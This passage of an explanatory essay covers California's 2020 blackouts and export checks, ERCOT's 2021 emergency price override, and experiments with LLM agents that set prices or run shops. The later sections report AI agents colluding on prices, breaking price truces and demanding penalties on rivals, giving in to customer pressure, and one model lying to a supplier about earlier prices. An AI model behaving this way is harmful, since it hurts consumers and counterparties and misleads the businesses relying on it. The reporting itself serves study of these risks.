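Those rules required utilities to contract for enough capacity to meet the peak demand of a typical year, plus 15%. Demand has a 50% chance of exceeding the typical peak, while the energy commission rated the August heat as a one-in-35-year event. The rules were also based on the hour of highest demand, in the late afternoon, when solar plants still produce a lot of power.

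Meeting demand is now harder in the early evening than in the late afternoon, even though people use less electricity. Between 4:56 and 6:51 pm on 14 August, wind and solar output fell by 5,431 MW and demand fell by less, so other sources had to supply more power. The planning rules credited wind and solar with about 4,300 MW of capacity, but in the critical evening hours of the two days their output averaged about 2,490 MW less than that. The assumption was unreliable because capacity that was sufficient at 5 pm could fall short by 7 pm.

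Other problems used up the remaining slack. Weather damage to a transmission line cut possible imports from the Pacific Northwest by about 650 MW. Several large gas plants failed suddenly, although the total gas capacity out of service was not unusually high. Customers were supposed to provide some capacity by reducing their use, but more than a third of it was unavailable. The monitor found no evidence that market manipulation had caused the results or that plant owners had faked outages.

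It is unknown whether fewer exports would have prevented the outages, but the quantities support the case that they would have. The unsupported exports were about three times the power cut ordered on 14 August and six times the one ordered on the 15th. A separate real-time market among western grids returned some of that power, sending CAISO an average of 1,346 MW during the first outage and 530 MW during the second. Even if CAISO had lost all of those transfers by cutting exports, it would have gained roughly 1,600 MW on the first evening and 2,400 MW on the second.

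But that calculation leaves out the imports that depended on exports in the other direction, and any emergency help the neighbours might have withheld. It also assumes that a working check would have rejected all 3,000 MW. The monitor found that total day-ahead offers could have supported the self-scheduled exports in almost every hour on those two days. Transmission limits kept some of the offered power out, so the check should still have cut some exports, but perhaps not all. CAISO, CPUC and CEC add that during both emergencies, supply from plants without capacity commitments to California exceeded total exports. If so, the exports did not necessarily use the capacity that Californian utilities had reserved.

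Cutting exports might also have moved the outages elsewhere. During the heatwave, six grid operators in the West declared the highest level of emergency, and WECC reports that several were one equipment failure away from disconnecting customers. An optimizer that gives Californian demand absolute priority may prevent outages in California by causing them in neighbouring areas. The monitor therefore wanted grid operators across the West to agree on common rules for cutting exports.

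The role of virtual bids is doubtful too. According to the agencies' report, virtual bids and the utilities' low bids made more exports seem possible on 14 and 15 August. But when the monitor reran the market without virtual bids, it found that virtual supply had mainly allowed the market to schedule more Californian demand on the 14th. On the 15th, virtual purchases exceeded virtual sales and led the market to schedule more generation, which should have helped. Virtual supply clearly increased exports only on the 17th, a day without outages. The invented example therefore fits the outage days best with the low bids but without the virtual supply.

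The utilities' bids for the critical hour on 14 August covered 97% of forecast demand. But the grid serves more than 40,000 MW, so the missing 3% was more than the cut CAISO later ordered.

### The September repair

CAISO first suspended virtual bidding, starting with the market for 18 August. Traders asked for more exports for that day than for any other during the heatwave, but the market approved considerably fewer than on the surrounding days. CAISO avoided further outages from 17 to 19 August, although it had not yet repaired the check. Public appeals to save electricity helped keep demand well below the forecast, and the state took emergency measures to free up more supply.

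CAISO fixed the problem by going back to using the scheduling run in the physical check, beginning with the market for 5 September, the start of the Labor Day weekend. The software again cut unsupported exports when supply was short. Exports that failed the check also lost their high priority in real time. Traders could bid for them again on the day, but those bids ranked below Californian demand.

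Another heatwave tested the change immediately. In most hours from 4 to 8 pm that weekend, the check eliminated almost all the exports the market had approved. Traders successfully resubmitted more than half of them in real time, but the total was still as much as 1,500 MW lower than the market had originally approved. California had no outages that weekend, even though CAISO reported peak demand of 47,236 MW on 6 September, slightly above the peak on 14 August.

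CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring believes the repair played a key role. Contracted capacity alone would again have been too small for the evening peaks, which gives this view some support. But other conditions had also changed, and operators again called on emergency programmes that pay customers to use less. The repaired check cut exports as intended that weekend, but the evidence doesn't establish that it prevented an outage.

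The monitor still objected that an export that passed the check had priority over Californian demand in real time, even if no specific plant supported it. If a large plant failed overnight, the approval would be out of date, and CAISO might again have to disconnect customers while exporting power.

### An override inside the demand forecast

CAISO's operators also raise the demand forecast by hand when they distrust it or want more plants available, and the optimizer then buys enough supply to meet the higher figure. These additions often ranged from 1,000 to 2,000 MW in the early evening, including during the August heatwave.

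Suppose the forecast is 45,000 MW and an operator enters 46,500 MW. The extra 1,500 MW is a safety margin, but the optimizer treats it as real demand. Adding this margin is often sensible, since solar output falls quickly in the evening and an unexpected shortage is far more expensive than some unused capacity. But raising the demand figure could not have freed the exported power in August, because the exports had priority over Californian demand however high the operators set it.

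But people who use the adjusted figure later may mistake it for a forecast. From mid-afternoon to mid-evening on 14 August, the utilities had scheduled an average of 97% of the day-ahead forecast but only 95% of the demand figure in the real-time software. Part of the difference arose because demand exceeded the forecast, but another part may be a margin the operators added. Anyone who overlooks that margin will blame the utilities for failing to buy power that no customer needed. An LLM agent that read the adjusted figure as a plain forecast might add a second safety margin to it.

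This override is more visible than Zillow's overlays were to investors, because CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring publishes data on it. The *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (Kurlinski, 2026) shows that operators added more to demand in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets than in the five-minute market when demand net of wind and solar peaked. If they add 1,500 MW in the earlier markets and 500 MW in the five-minute market, CAISO secures 1,000 MW that the five-minute market does not require. This tends to lower the final price, which then doesn't reflect how tight supply seemed to the operators an hour before. The evening additions shrank in late 2025, according to the department's *Q4 2025 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026).

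Operators make a similar adjustment to the demand forecast in the day-ahead physical check. In May 2026 CAISO began covering much of the same uncertainty openly, by paying plants for "imbalance reserves", capacity that can respond if the day-ahead forecasts are wrong. According to Hildebrandt's *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2026), the adjustments averaged 125 MW in July 2026, down from 835 MW in July 2025. Operators made none in May 2026 and made them on only two days in June. CAISO's *Monthly extended day ahead market EDAM performance report for Jul 2026* (2026) reports that adjustments were in place 19% of the time, down from 61% a year earlier, and attributes part of the drop to the new reserves.

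The reserves cost about $10.6 million from May to July across CAISO and the two other grid areas that had joined its day-ahead market. They give the safety margin a stated size and price, which a hand-entered addition to demand lacks. However, the upward capacity bought through the physical check hardly changed, at about 1,550 MW an hour compared with 1,470 MW a year earlier. Day-ahead prices averaged about $26 per megawatt-hour in those three months, whereas they had reached the $1,000 cap in August 2020. Operators may well return to larger manual adjustments when supply next runs short.

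## Texas, February 2021: an emergency price override stayed on too long

Texas regulators ordered a price override publicly, during an emergency, whereas California's operators routinely raised the demand forecast by hand. A winter storm had forced the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to cut off power to millions of customers, yet its software was producing prices far below the legal maximum. The state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, told ERCOT to correct this, and ERCOT raised the price to the maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh). ERCOT kept the price there for 33 hours after withdrawing its last order to disconnect customers.

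ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Early on 15 February, plants began failing in the cold as demand soared. At the worst point, nearly half of generating capacity was out of service, and ERCOT had told utilities to disconnect 20,000 MW of demand. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. Nine minutes below that level would have brought the grid down, according to the Texas Supreme Court's opinion in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (Hecht, 2024).

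### How ERCOT computes a price

Every five minutes, ERCOT's software computes the cheapest dispatch and the energy price that follows from it. Texas pays generators only for the electricity they produce, whereas some other markets also pay them to be available. A plant that runs on only a few days a year must therefore earn its whole income on those days, so the rules let prices rise steeply when reserves are scarce. They do this through two additions to the energy price, called adders:

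> price = energy price + reserve adder + reliability adder

The reserve adder grows as spare capacity shrinks. The formula appears in London Economics International's *Analysis of ERCOT market prices during February 2021 winter storm event* (2021), a study commissioned by the power company Vistra. Without a term for plants that are offline but can start quickly, it is:

> reserve adder = ½ × (9,000 − energy price) × probability that reserves run short

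The $9,000 was both the cap on offers and the "value of lost load", an official estimate of what a customer would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour.

The reliability adder corrects the price when ERCOT takes emergency measures. If ERCOT orders an extra plant to run, the added supply lowers the price just when the grid is in trouble. The software therefore solves the dispatch a second time as if ERCOT had not intervened, and adds the difference between the two prices, up to the cap.

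### Why disconnecting customers lowered the price

Suppose Texans want 70 units of electricity, but the plants still running can produce only 50. The operator keeps 3 units in reserve and disconnects 23 units of demand. The demand figure in the software is now 47, so supply appears sufficient. If the last plant needed charges $1,000 and reserves have a 5% chance of running short, the reserve adder is ½ × 8,000 × 0.05, or $200.

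| | Ordinary rules | Disconnected demand added back |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in the second run | 47 | 70 |
| Available supply | 50 | 50 |
| Energy price | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Reserve adder | $200 | $200 |
| Reliability adder | $0 | $7,800 |
| Price | $1,200 | $9,000 |

The figures are invented, but prices across Texas did fall to about $1,200 at times on 15 February. The commission gave that number in its order that day, which Chevron Phillips Chemical (2021) later attached to a complaint about its electricity costs. Potomac Economics' *2021 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2022), the annual review by the market's independent monitor, says the reliability adder offset the price effects of several kinds of emergency measure but not those of forced disconnections.

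The software apparently followed the published rules when it set the low prices. London Economics International applied those rules to that day's data and came within 1% of the actual prices on average. The commission later blamed a computer glitch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas watchdog says grid operator made $16-billion error*. ERCOT did find a software error that had affected prices on 15 February, but when it corrected them in April, no category of payment changed by more than about $353,000 (*Board-Approved Price Correction*, 2021).

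### From the order to a fixed 20,000 megawatts

The commission met on the evening of 15 February. It wrote that "if customer load is being shed, scarcity is at its maximum," and that the price should be at its highest too. It directed ERCOT, the grid operator, to make prices reflect the demand the operator was disconnecting. It also told ERCOT to correct earlier prices, but withdrew that instruction the next day.

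ERCOT's software had no field for disconnected customers. ERCOT instead used a field meant for blocks of customers that move between its grid and neighbouring ones, and entered the megawatts it had ordered utilities to disconnect. This raised demand only in the second run, which sets the reliability adder, so it changed the price without directly changing which plants ERCOT told to run. ERCOT (2021) told market participants that the override took effect at 22:15.

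In its first notice about the override, ERCOT said the adjustment would equal the megawatts disconnected in each five-minute interval. Such an override ends automatically, because the adjustment falls to zero when the last customers may be reconnected. But ERCOT also said in the notice that it would keep the change "until the Commission directs otherwise". According to London Economics International, the adjustment tracked the disconnected megawatts until 20:45 on 17 February. ERCOT then fixed it at 20,000 MW.

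ERCOT withdrew the last disconnection order at 23:55 that night. At 7:46 the next morning, ERCOT (2021) announced that many customers still had no power and that it would keep adjusting the price until the highest emergency level ended. That level ended at about 9:00 on 19 February.

A fixed number counts customers twice once they are reconnected. In the example, suppose supply recovers to 80 units and the operator reconnects everyone. Real demand is 70, which leaves 10 units to spare. But if the second run still includes the 23 units, its demand is 93 and the price stays at $9,000.

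London Economics International estimated what prices would have been without the commission's orders:

| Period | Average price charged | Estimate without the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February, from 22:15 | $9,000 | $5,168 |
| 16 February | $9,000 | $4,194 |
| 17 February | $9,000 | $2,614 |
| 18 February | $9,000 | $758 |
| 19 February, until 9:00 | $8,840 | $965 |

The commission also suspended a safeguard that could have raised prices instead of limiting them. Once generators had earned three times the annual cost of a new plant, a lower price cap was supposed to protect customers for the rest of the year. That cap was $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was greater. Gas normally cost about $3 per million British thermal units, but during the storm it rose above $400, so the "lower" cap could have reached $20,000. The commission suspended the cap until after its next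 regular meeting and restored it on 3 March, when gas prices had settled. Unlike the price adjustment, this suspension had a date for review.

### What the $16 billion measures

Potomac Economics (2021) estimated in a letter to the commission that ERCOT had overpriced energy by $16 billion after the disconnections ended. The monitor's director told the Los Angeles Times that this exceeded the cost of all power traded in real time in 2020. But much of the money was never paid, because many utilities own power plants or had already bought their electricity.

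| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $16 billion | Overpricing of all energy in the real-time market |
| $3.2 billion | Change in net payments for energy |
| $1 billion | Payments to generators for energy nobody needed |
| $0.9 billion | Reserves priced above the $9,000 cap |

Correcting the last three items would have changed ERCOT's settlements by $5.1 billion. That total accounts for day-ahead purchases and for companies that both produce and buy power, but not for private forward contracts, which ERCOT does not settle. Suppose a utility's customers use 100 MWh, its own plants produce 90, and the override raises the price by $8,242 per MWh. The overpricing on all 100 MWh is $824,200, but the utility pays ERCOT only $82,420 more. If a private contract fixes the price of the last 10 MWh, the utility loses nothing, although the $82,420 still appears in ERCOT's accounts.

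The override directly caused the payments for unneeded energy. Suppose a plant can produce 100 MWh in an hour for $100 each, but ERCOT needs only 60. At a price of $9,000 per MWh, the owner would make a profit of $8,900 on each of the other 40 by producing and selling them. ERCOT has to compensate the owner for not producing them, which costs $356,000. It spreads such costs over all the companies that supply customers, including those that had bought enough power in advance, so companies can't protect themselves by contract.

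The $0.9 billion resulted from a separate error. ERCOT buys reserves a day ahead, and it had set the software's penalty for a reserve shortage above the $9,000 cap. Partly for that reason, reserves at times cost more than $25,000 per megawatt, which was more than the price of the supply they were there to protect. Without the $0.9 billion, the changes attributable to the override total about $4.2 billion.

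### Did the grid still need a $9,000 price?

ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, told legislators that ERCOT had held the price deliberately and that "it was not an error." Magness (2021), in *Texas House State Affairs Committee*, argued that plants that had come back online were failing again, and that forecast demand for the next two mornings exceeded the available generation. ERCOT also could not predict how fast utilities would reconnect people. Large industrial users had shut down because of the price, and their sudden return could have caused new outages.

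The danger was still real on 18 February, when more than 40,000 MW of generation was out of service and about 426,000 customers had no power that afternoon, as S&P Global (2021) reported. It is unclear whether the high price helped to keep plants running. Many had stopped because equipment had frozen or fuel had run out, which a higher price doesn't quickly fix. ERCOT reported no net gain in generation on 16 February, the first full day at $9,000. The weather was still severe, so supply might have been even lower at a lower price. But Arthur D'Andrea, who became the commission's chairman in March, called the problem "more physical than market-based".

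Potomac Economics supported the original order. It objected to the override continuing on 18 February, when ERCOT had more generation online than it needed, at offers well below $9,000. ERCOT could also order individual plants to stay on and guarantee their operating costs, a standard procedure that would have protected supply without raising the price of every megawatt-hour. Potomac accepted that generators could have taken ERCOT's notice as such an order, and it did not oppose compensating any that would lose money if prices were corrected.

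The argument about industrial users is stronger. A fall from $9,000 to under $1,000 around midnight might have led factories to resume using power just before a difficult morning. The London Economics estimates can't test this, because they assume companies would have behaved the same way at lower prices. But ERCOT could have lowered the price in steps. By holding it at the cap, ERCOT postponed the sudden fall until the 19th, when supply had recovered further. Its case for holding the price is therefore most convincing for the morning of the 18th and weaker for the next 24 hours.

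ERCOT needed the commission's permission to set a high price, even if it had a good reason for one. The commission had tied its order to the disconnections, and it could have met again at short notice, as it had on the 15th. Instead, ERCOT discussed the matter with the commission's chair, DeAnn Walker. Magness later testified that Walker, citing the governor, had instructed him to do whatever was necessary to stop the outages from returning (KUT, 2022).

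### Why nobody corrected the price

Potomac Economics recommended a correction on 4 March, and the commission refused the next day. D'Andrea said companies had made decisions based on the published prices, and that it was "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg". Futures contracts tied to ERCOT's prices were due to settle at 4 pm that day, according to Watson (2021).

A hypothetical contract shows why that deadline mattered. A generator sells 100 MWh through ERCOT, and a retailer buys 100 MWh. They agreed on a price of $50 per MWh, so the generator pays the retailer whatever ERCOT charges above that. ERCOT first charges $9,000 per MWh and later corrects the price to $758.

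| | Retailer | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | pays $5,000 | receives $5,000 |
| Correction before the contract settles | pays $5,000 | receives $5,000 |
| Correction afterwards | gains $819,200 | loses $819,200 |

D'Andrea said of correcting the price, "You don't know who you're hurting." If the contract is still open, a correction changes both sets of payments, and the changes cancel out. If the contract has already settled at $9,000, the retailer keeps that payout and also gets a refund from ERCOT, while the generator has to return most of its income after already paying the retailer.

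A week later, Potomac Economics acknowledged that many futures had settled and that a full correction had become harder. It asked the commission to correct at least the two smaller items, the payments for unneeded energy and the overpriced reserves, because companies could hardly protect themselves against those. On 15 March the state Senate passed a bill to force a correction by the 20th, but it stalled in the House. Generators also opposed repricing, warning that it would discourage investment. Vistra argued against repricing in early March. The same month, its subsidiary Luminant went to court to overturn the commission's orders. Luminant says it lost a net $1 billion by buying power at $9,000 during the storm.

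Leaving the price unchanged also did harm. Market participants failed to pay more than $3 billion that they owed ERCOT for the whole storm, several retailers left the market, and Brazos, the state's largest power cooperative, filed for bankruptcy.

ERCOT had the technical means to correct prices. It made the small correction for 15 February, and *Real-Time Market Resettlements for Operating Days February 17-19, 2021* (ERCOT, 2021) records that it recalculated payments for 17 to 19 February after granting certain disputes. The commission also made ERCOT take back payments for reserves that generators had failed to provide. The override was harder to undo because other companies had based contracts and payments on the price.

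### An end condition, an owner and a way back

Anyone who sets an override should state when it ends. In three days, ERCOT and the commission named three conditions for ending this one: the end of the disconnections, a new instruction from the commission, and the end of the highest emergency level. The first would have ended the override without another decision, but ERCOT abandoned it when it fixed the number at 20,000 MW. If the override had expired every 12 hours unless renewed, ERCOT would have had to justify it again on February 18.

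An emergency override also needs a person or body that must decide whether to renew it. The commission had issued the order, ERCOT had changed its scope, and the chair had given instructions in private. The monitor could advise but could not change the price. Errors are easiest to reverse before others rely on them, so ERCOT could have marked the prices as provisional and set a date for review before the futures settled.

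Anyone in the Texas market could read ERCOT's notice on the morning of 18 February, whereas Zillow's investors did not know about the alleged overlays on its offers. Magness lists a consultation with the monitor and Walker an hour before ERCOT published the notice. According to the state's lieutenant governor, the monitor told ERCOT that day that the price was wrong. Most of the 33 hours were still to come, so critics had time to object, but publishing the notice did not end the override. An LLM agent told to "keep the price at the maximum until further notice" would also risk leaving the override on too long, and a later summary of its context might drop the reason for the instruction.

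### Courts, the cap and the software

In March 2023 the Texas Court of Appeals held in *Luminant Energy Company LLC v. Public Utility Commission of Texas* that the commission had exceeded its authority, because state law prohibited it from setting prices. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024. Hecht reasoned that the law's preference for competition sometimes has to yield to grid reliability, and that judges should not second-guess whether the orders were necessary. The court upheld the orders but did not decide whether ERCOT had applied them for too long. The commission's lawyers had repeated D'Andrea's comparison to unscrambling an egg, but the court was less pessimistic and wrote that one could "potentially" do it. The court also dismissed a related case, which ended the legal challenges to the commission's storm pricing, according to TCJL.

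All three commissioners had resigned by then, and legislators had changed how the commission may instruct ERCOT. Since September 2023, the commission has had to use a formal proceeding, a rule or a written order approved by a majority. It may give verbal instructions only in urgent situations, under criteria and a process set in advance. These changes make it clearer who is responsible for an override, but the provisions Hecht describes don't require overrides to expire.

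ERCOT and the monitor also got reserve prices limited to the general cap, and the commission stopped tying the lower cap to the price of gas. A larger software project was meant to improve prices during shortages by choosing energy and reserves together every five minutes. ERCOT postponed it because of problems found after the storm, and in May 2022 Potomac Economics was urging ERCOT to prioritize it.

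The commission cut the main price cap from $9,000 to $5,000 in January 2022. If the estimate of $758 for 18 February is right, an override left on too long would now overprice each megawatt-hour by $4,242 instead of $8,242.

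## LLM agents that set prices and run shops

The pricing software in the earlier cases followed rules or formulas that people had written, but other programs learn a strategy by trial and error. Before anyone used an LLM to set prices, economists were studying whether such programs raise them. In *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices, updated its estimates of the profit that followed, and came to favour the most profitable ones. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one program lowered its price, the other did too, and the punishment faded over several rounds.

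German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic pricing and competition*, inferred which stations used pricing software from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose only where both seemed to have adopted the software. A program that only forecast demand better should also have helped a station that adopted it alone, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. But the researchers could not observe what the software had learned, or whether it learned at all.

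Learning programs like those Calvano and colleagues used often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains. An LLM needs no training for a particular market, so a shopkeeper can put one to work with a paragraph of instructions.

### Two LLMs in one market

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested LLM agents in nearly the same simulated market. Two firms each had an agent that set a price in each of 300 rounds. Before each decision, the LLM received its unit cost, a maximum price, both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its prompt did not explain how demand worked or mention that its competitor was a program. Its instructions gave long-run profit as the top priority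 and didn't mention cooperation.

If the unit cost is 1 and the firms charge a and b, the market works like this:

> units sold by firm A = 100 × e^(4(2 − a)) / (e^(4(2 − a)) + e^(4(2 − b)) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. At a price of 1.47, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, and this is the competitive level. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The formula gives these profits per round:

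| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Firm A can gain about 7 by undercutting the monopoly price for one round. But it loses more than 11 in every later round in which both firms charge 1.47, so even a short price war would wipe out the gain.

The first results came from GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24 and no longer show what current models do. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. The "profit" wording repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The "undercutting" wording encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting wording and were substantially higher with the profit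 wording, sometimes even above the monopoly price. Agents with the profit wording also knew that lower prices sell more, and answered correctly all 20 times the researchers asked, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

Researchers tried to lower prices by changing the agents' instructions, but failed. In theory, a firm that cares less about the future has less reason to avoid a price war, so they changed the wording about undercutting to say that early profits are better than late ones. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, which a manager could not have predicted from reading the instructions. Perhaps any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, led the LLM to write more about it.

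### Did fear of a price war keep prices high?

GPT-4's plans mentioned avoiding price wars, but an LLM's stated reasons may not determine its output. Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether such remarks affected prices, using a method they call implantation. They reset a run to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with one sentence advising against starting a price war, erased its other notes, and let the LLM choose the price again. Across 3,024 such tests, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The researchers erased the notes in both cases, so that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

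The sentences affected the price, but 0.039 is small compared with the gap of at least 0.2 between the agents' average prices and the competitive level. The effect might add up over many rounds, but the tests covered only one round at a time.

Actual retaliation was mild. With the profit wording, when one firm cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 in the next round, and part of that response persisted. If the same pattern held for a large, permanent cut, the competitor's price would eventually fall by about a fifth as much. A firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would then face a competitor charging 1.87 and earn 39 a round instead of 34. This estimate is based on small price changes, and a large cut might provoke a sharper reaction. But when Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit wording with one given the undercutting wording, the undercutting agent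 earned more. High prices in this market seem to depend partly on agents not trying hard enough to undercut each other.

A firm could therefore profit by giving its agent more aggressive instructions than its competitor's. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) likewise found that high prices were harder to sustain when agents differed, such as when one was patient and the other short-sighted, although differences in model size alone had little effect. The study also tested an instruction to avoid collusion that didn't explain how. Two patient agents given this instruction charged an average of 1.04, 29% below the competitive price. If the unit cost was 1, as in the earlier experiment, each firm earned about a tenth of the competitive profit, and few owners would keep such an instruction for long.

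### Newer models in the same market

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-wording test with GPT-5.2. Its prices averaged 1.79 over 21 runs, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, though the median was 1.72. They did not repeat the undercutting wording, so the replication doesn't show whether newer models are as sensitive to phrasing. Their follow-up work also found prices above the competitive level, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

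US antitrust law may not reach such cases. Slides for a talk on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski, 2025) quote Judge Richard Posner, who wrote that the law forbids sellers to agree not to compete but doesn't require them to compete. Asking an agent whether it will cause collusion is no safeguard either. GPT-4 said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

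### Project Vend: a shop with real customers

The agents in these experiments could only set a price, and nobody could talk to them. In early 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices in the checkout system and dealt with customers on the office chat. People restocked the shelves. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, which were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

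The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which were a fad among the staff, without checking what they cost, and its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them too cheaply. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods, from a bag of crisps to a cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius said it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15.

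These errors don't average out, because customers ask only for lower prices. They can also ask again. If an agent gives in to a request with probability p and each attempt is independent, then:

> chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that refuses 95% of requests has a 64% chance of giving in at least once in 20 requests. Customers can then tell one another which argument worked.

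Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, in which the shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its quoted prices became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required lookup among the most effective changes. But the model, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and the staff had begun to tire of haggling, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of these.

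Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic put a second agent, "Seymour Cash", in charge of Claudius, with sales targets and the power to refuse discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An invented example shows how this can make things worse. A shop sells 100 items that cost $10 each for $15. At first it gives 50 customers a $3 discount and refunds five others in full, who keep the goods. Its profit is $275. If discounts fall to ten and refunds rise to 15, the profit is $245, although a manager who tracks only discounts will see a great success. (Zillow's alleged overlays had a similar flaw, since managers chose them to meet a purchase target.)

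Seymour Cash, the second agent, approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied. It ran on the same underlying model as the first agent, and Anthropic found that the two shared many blind spots. Like California's physical check, the second agent was least reliable where the first had already gone wrong.

Determined customers could still exploit the improved shop. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the system, and they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

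Newer agents have also run real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with their own business ideas and compete to make a profit. Eight of the online shops on display in December 2026 had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503. If the shops were new, the losses may just be start-up costs.

### Vending-Bench: a year in simulation

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulated vending business, where it can compare models under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops. These breakdowns did not coincide with a full context window, so a shortage of memory probably didn't cause them.

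The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each model $500 and a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Only the final bank balance counts. The best and newest models had reached these averages by 24 September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
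|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in July 2026. Each paid $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). When Opus 5 matched the price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. The management answered every report with the same noncommittal message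 and never intervened.

TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognized at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors.

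Two months later, however, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models in its title. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530. The three models' average balance was about $8,850, compared with roughly $5,900 for the July group, so agents don't need a cartel to do well in this market. The models did lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts.

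The record of Claude models in 2026 doesn't follow a steady trend. The table combines these results with Futurism's report on Opus 4.6 and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Price agreements with competitors |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel that sold water at $3 |
| May | Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less than earlier models |
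| June | Fable 5 | Was the only one of three models to initiate collusion |
| July | Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September | Opus 5.5 | Considered collusion about 30 times and always rejected it |

A shop that switched to each new model would have changed its conduct towards competitors several times in eight months without anyone editing the instructions. Opus 5.5's refusals concern explicit agreements, so they don't show whether two copies of it would keep prices high without communicating, as GPT-5.2 did.

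### Compared with a fixed rule

An LLM agent could recognize that a $23.7 million price for a biology book is an error and stop, which neither bookseller's rule could do. But it also has to act on what it recognizes. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff refrigerator that had it for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out.

A fixed rule, on the other hand, ignores what customers say, so no customer could have persuaded bordeebook's software to drop its 27% markup. A fixed rule is also easier to check in advance. Multiplying the two booksellers' factors was enough to predict that their prices would keep rising. Fish and colleagues needed dozens of runs to learn how one extra sentence changed GPT-4's prices, and those results may not hold for a new model.

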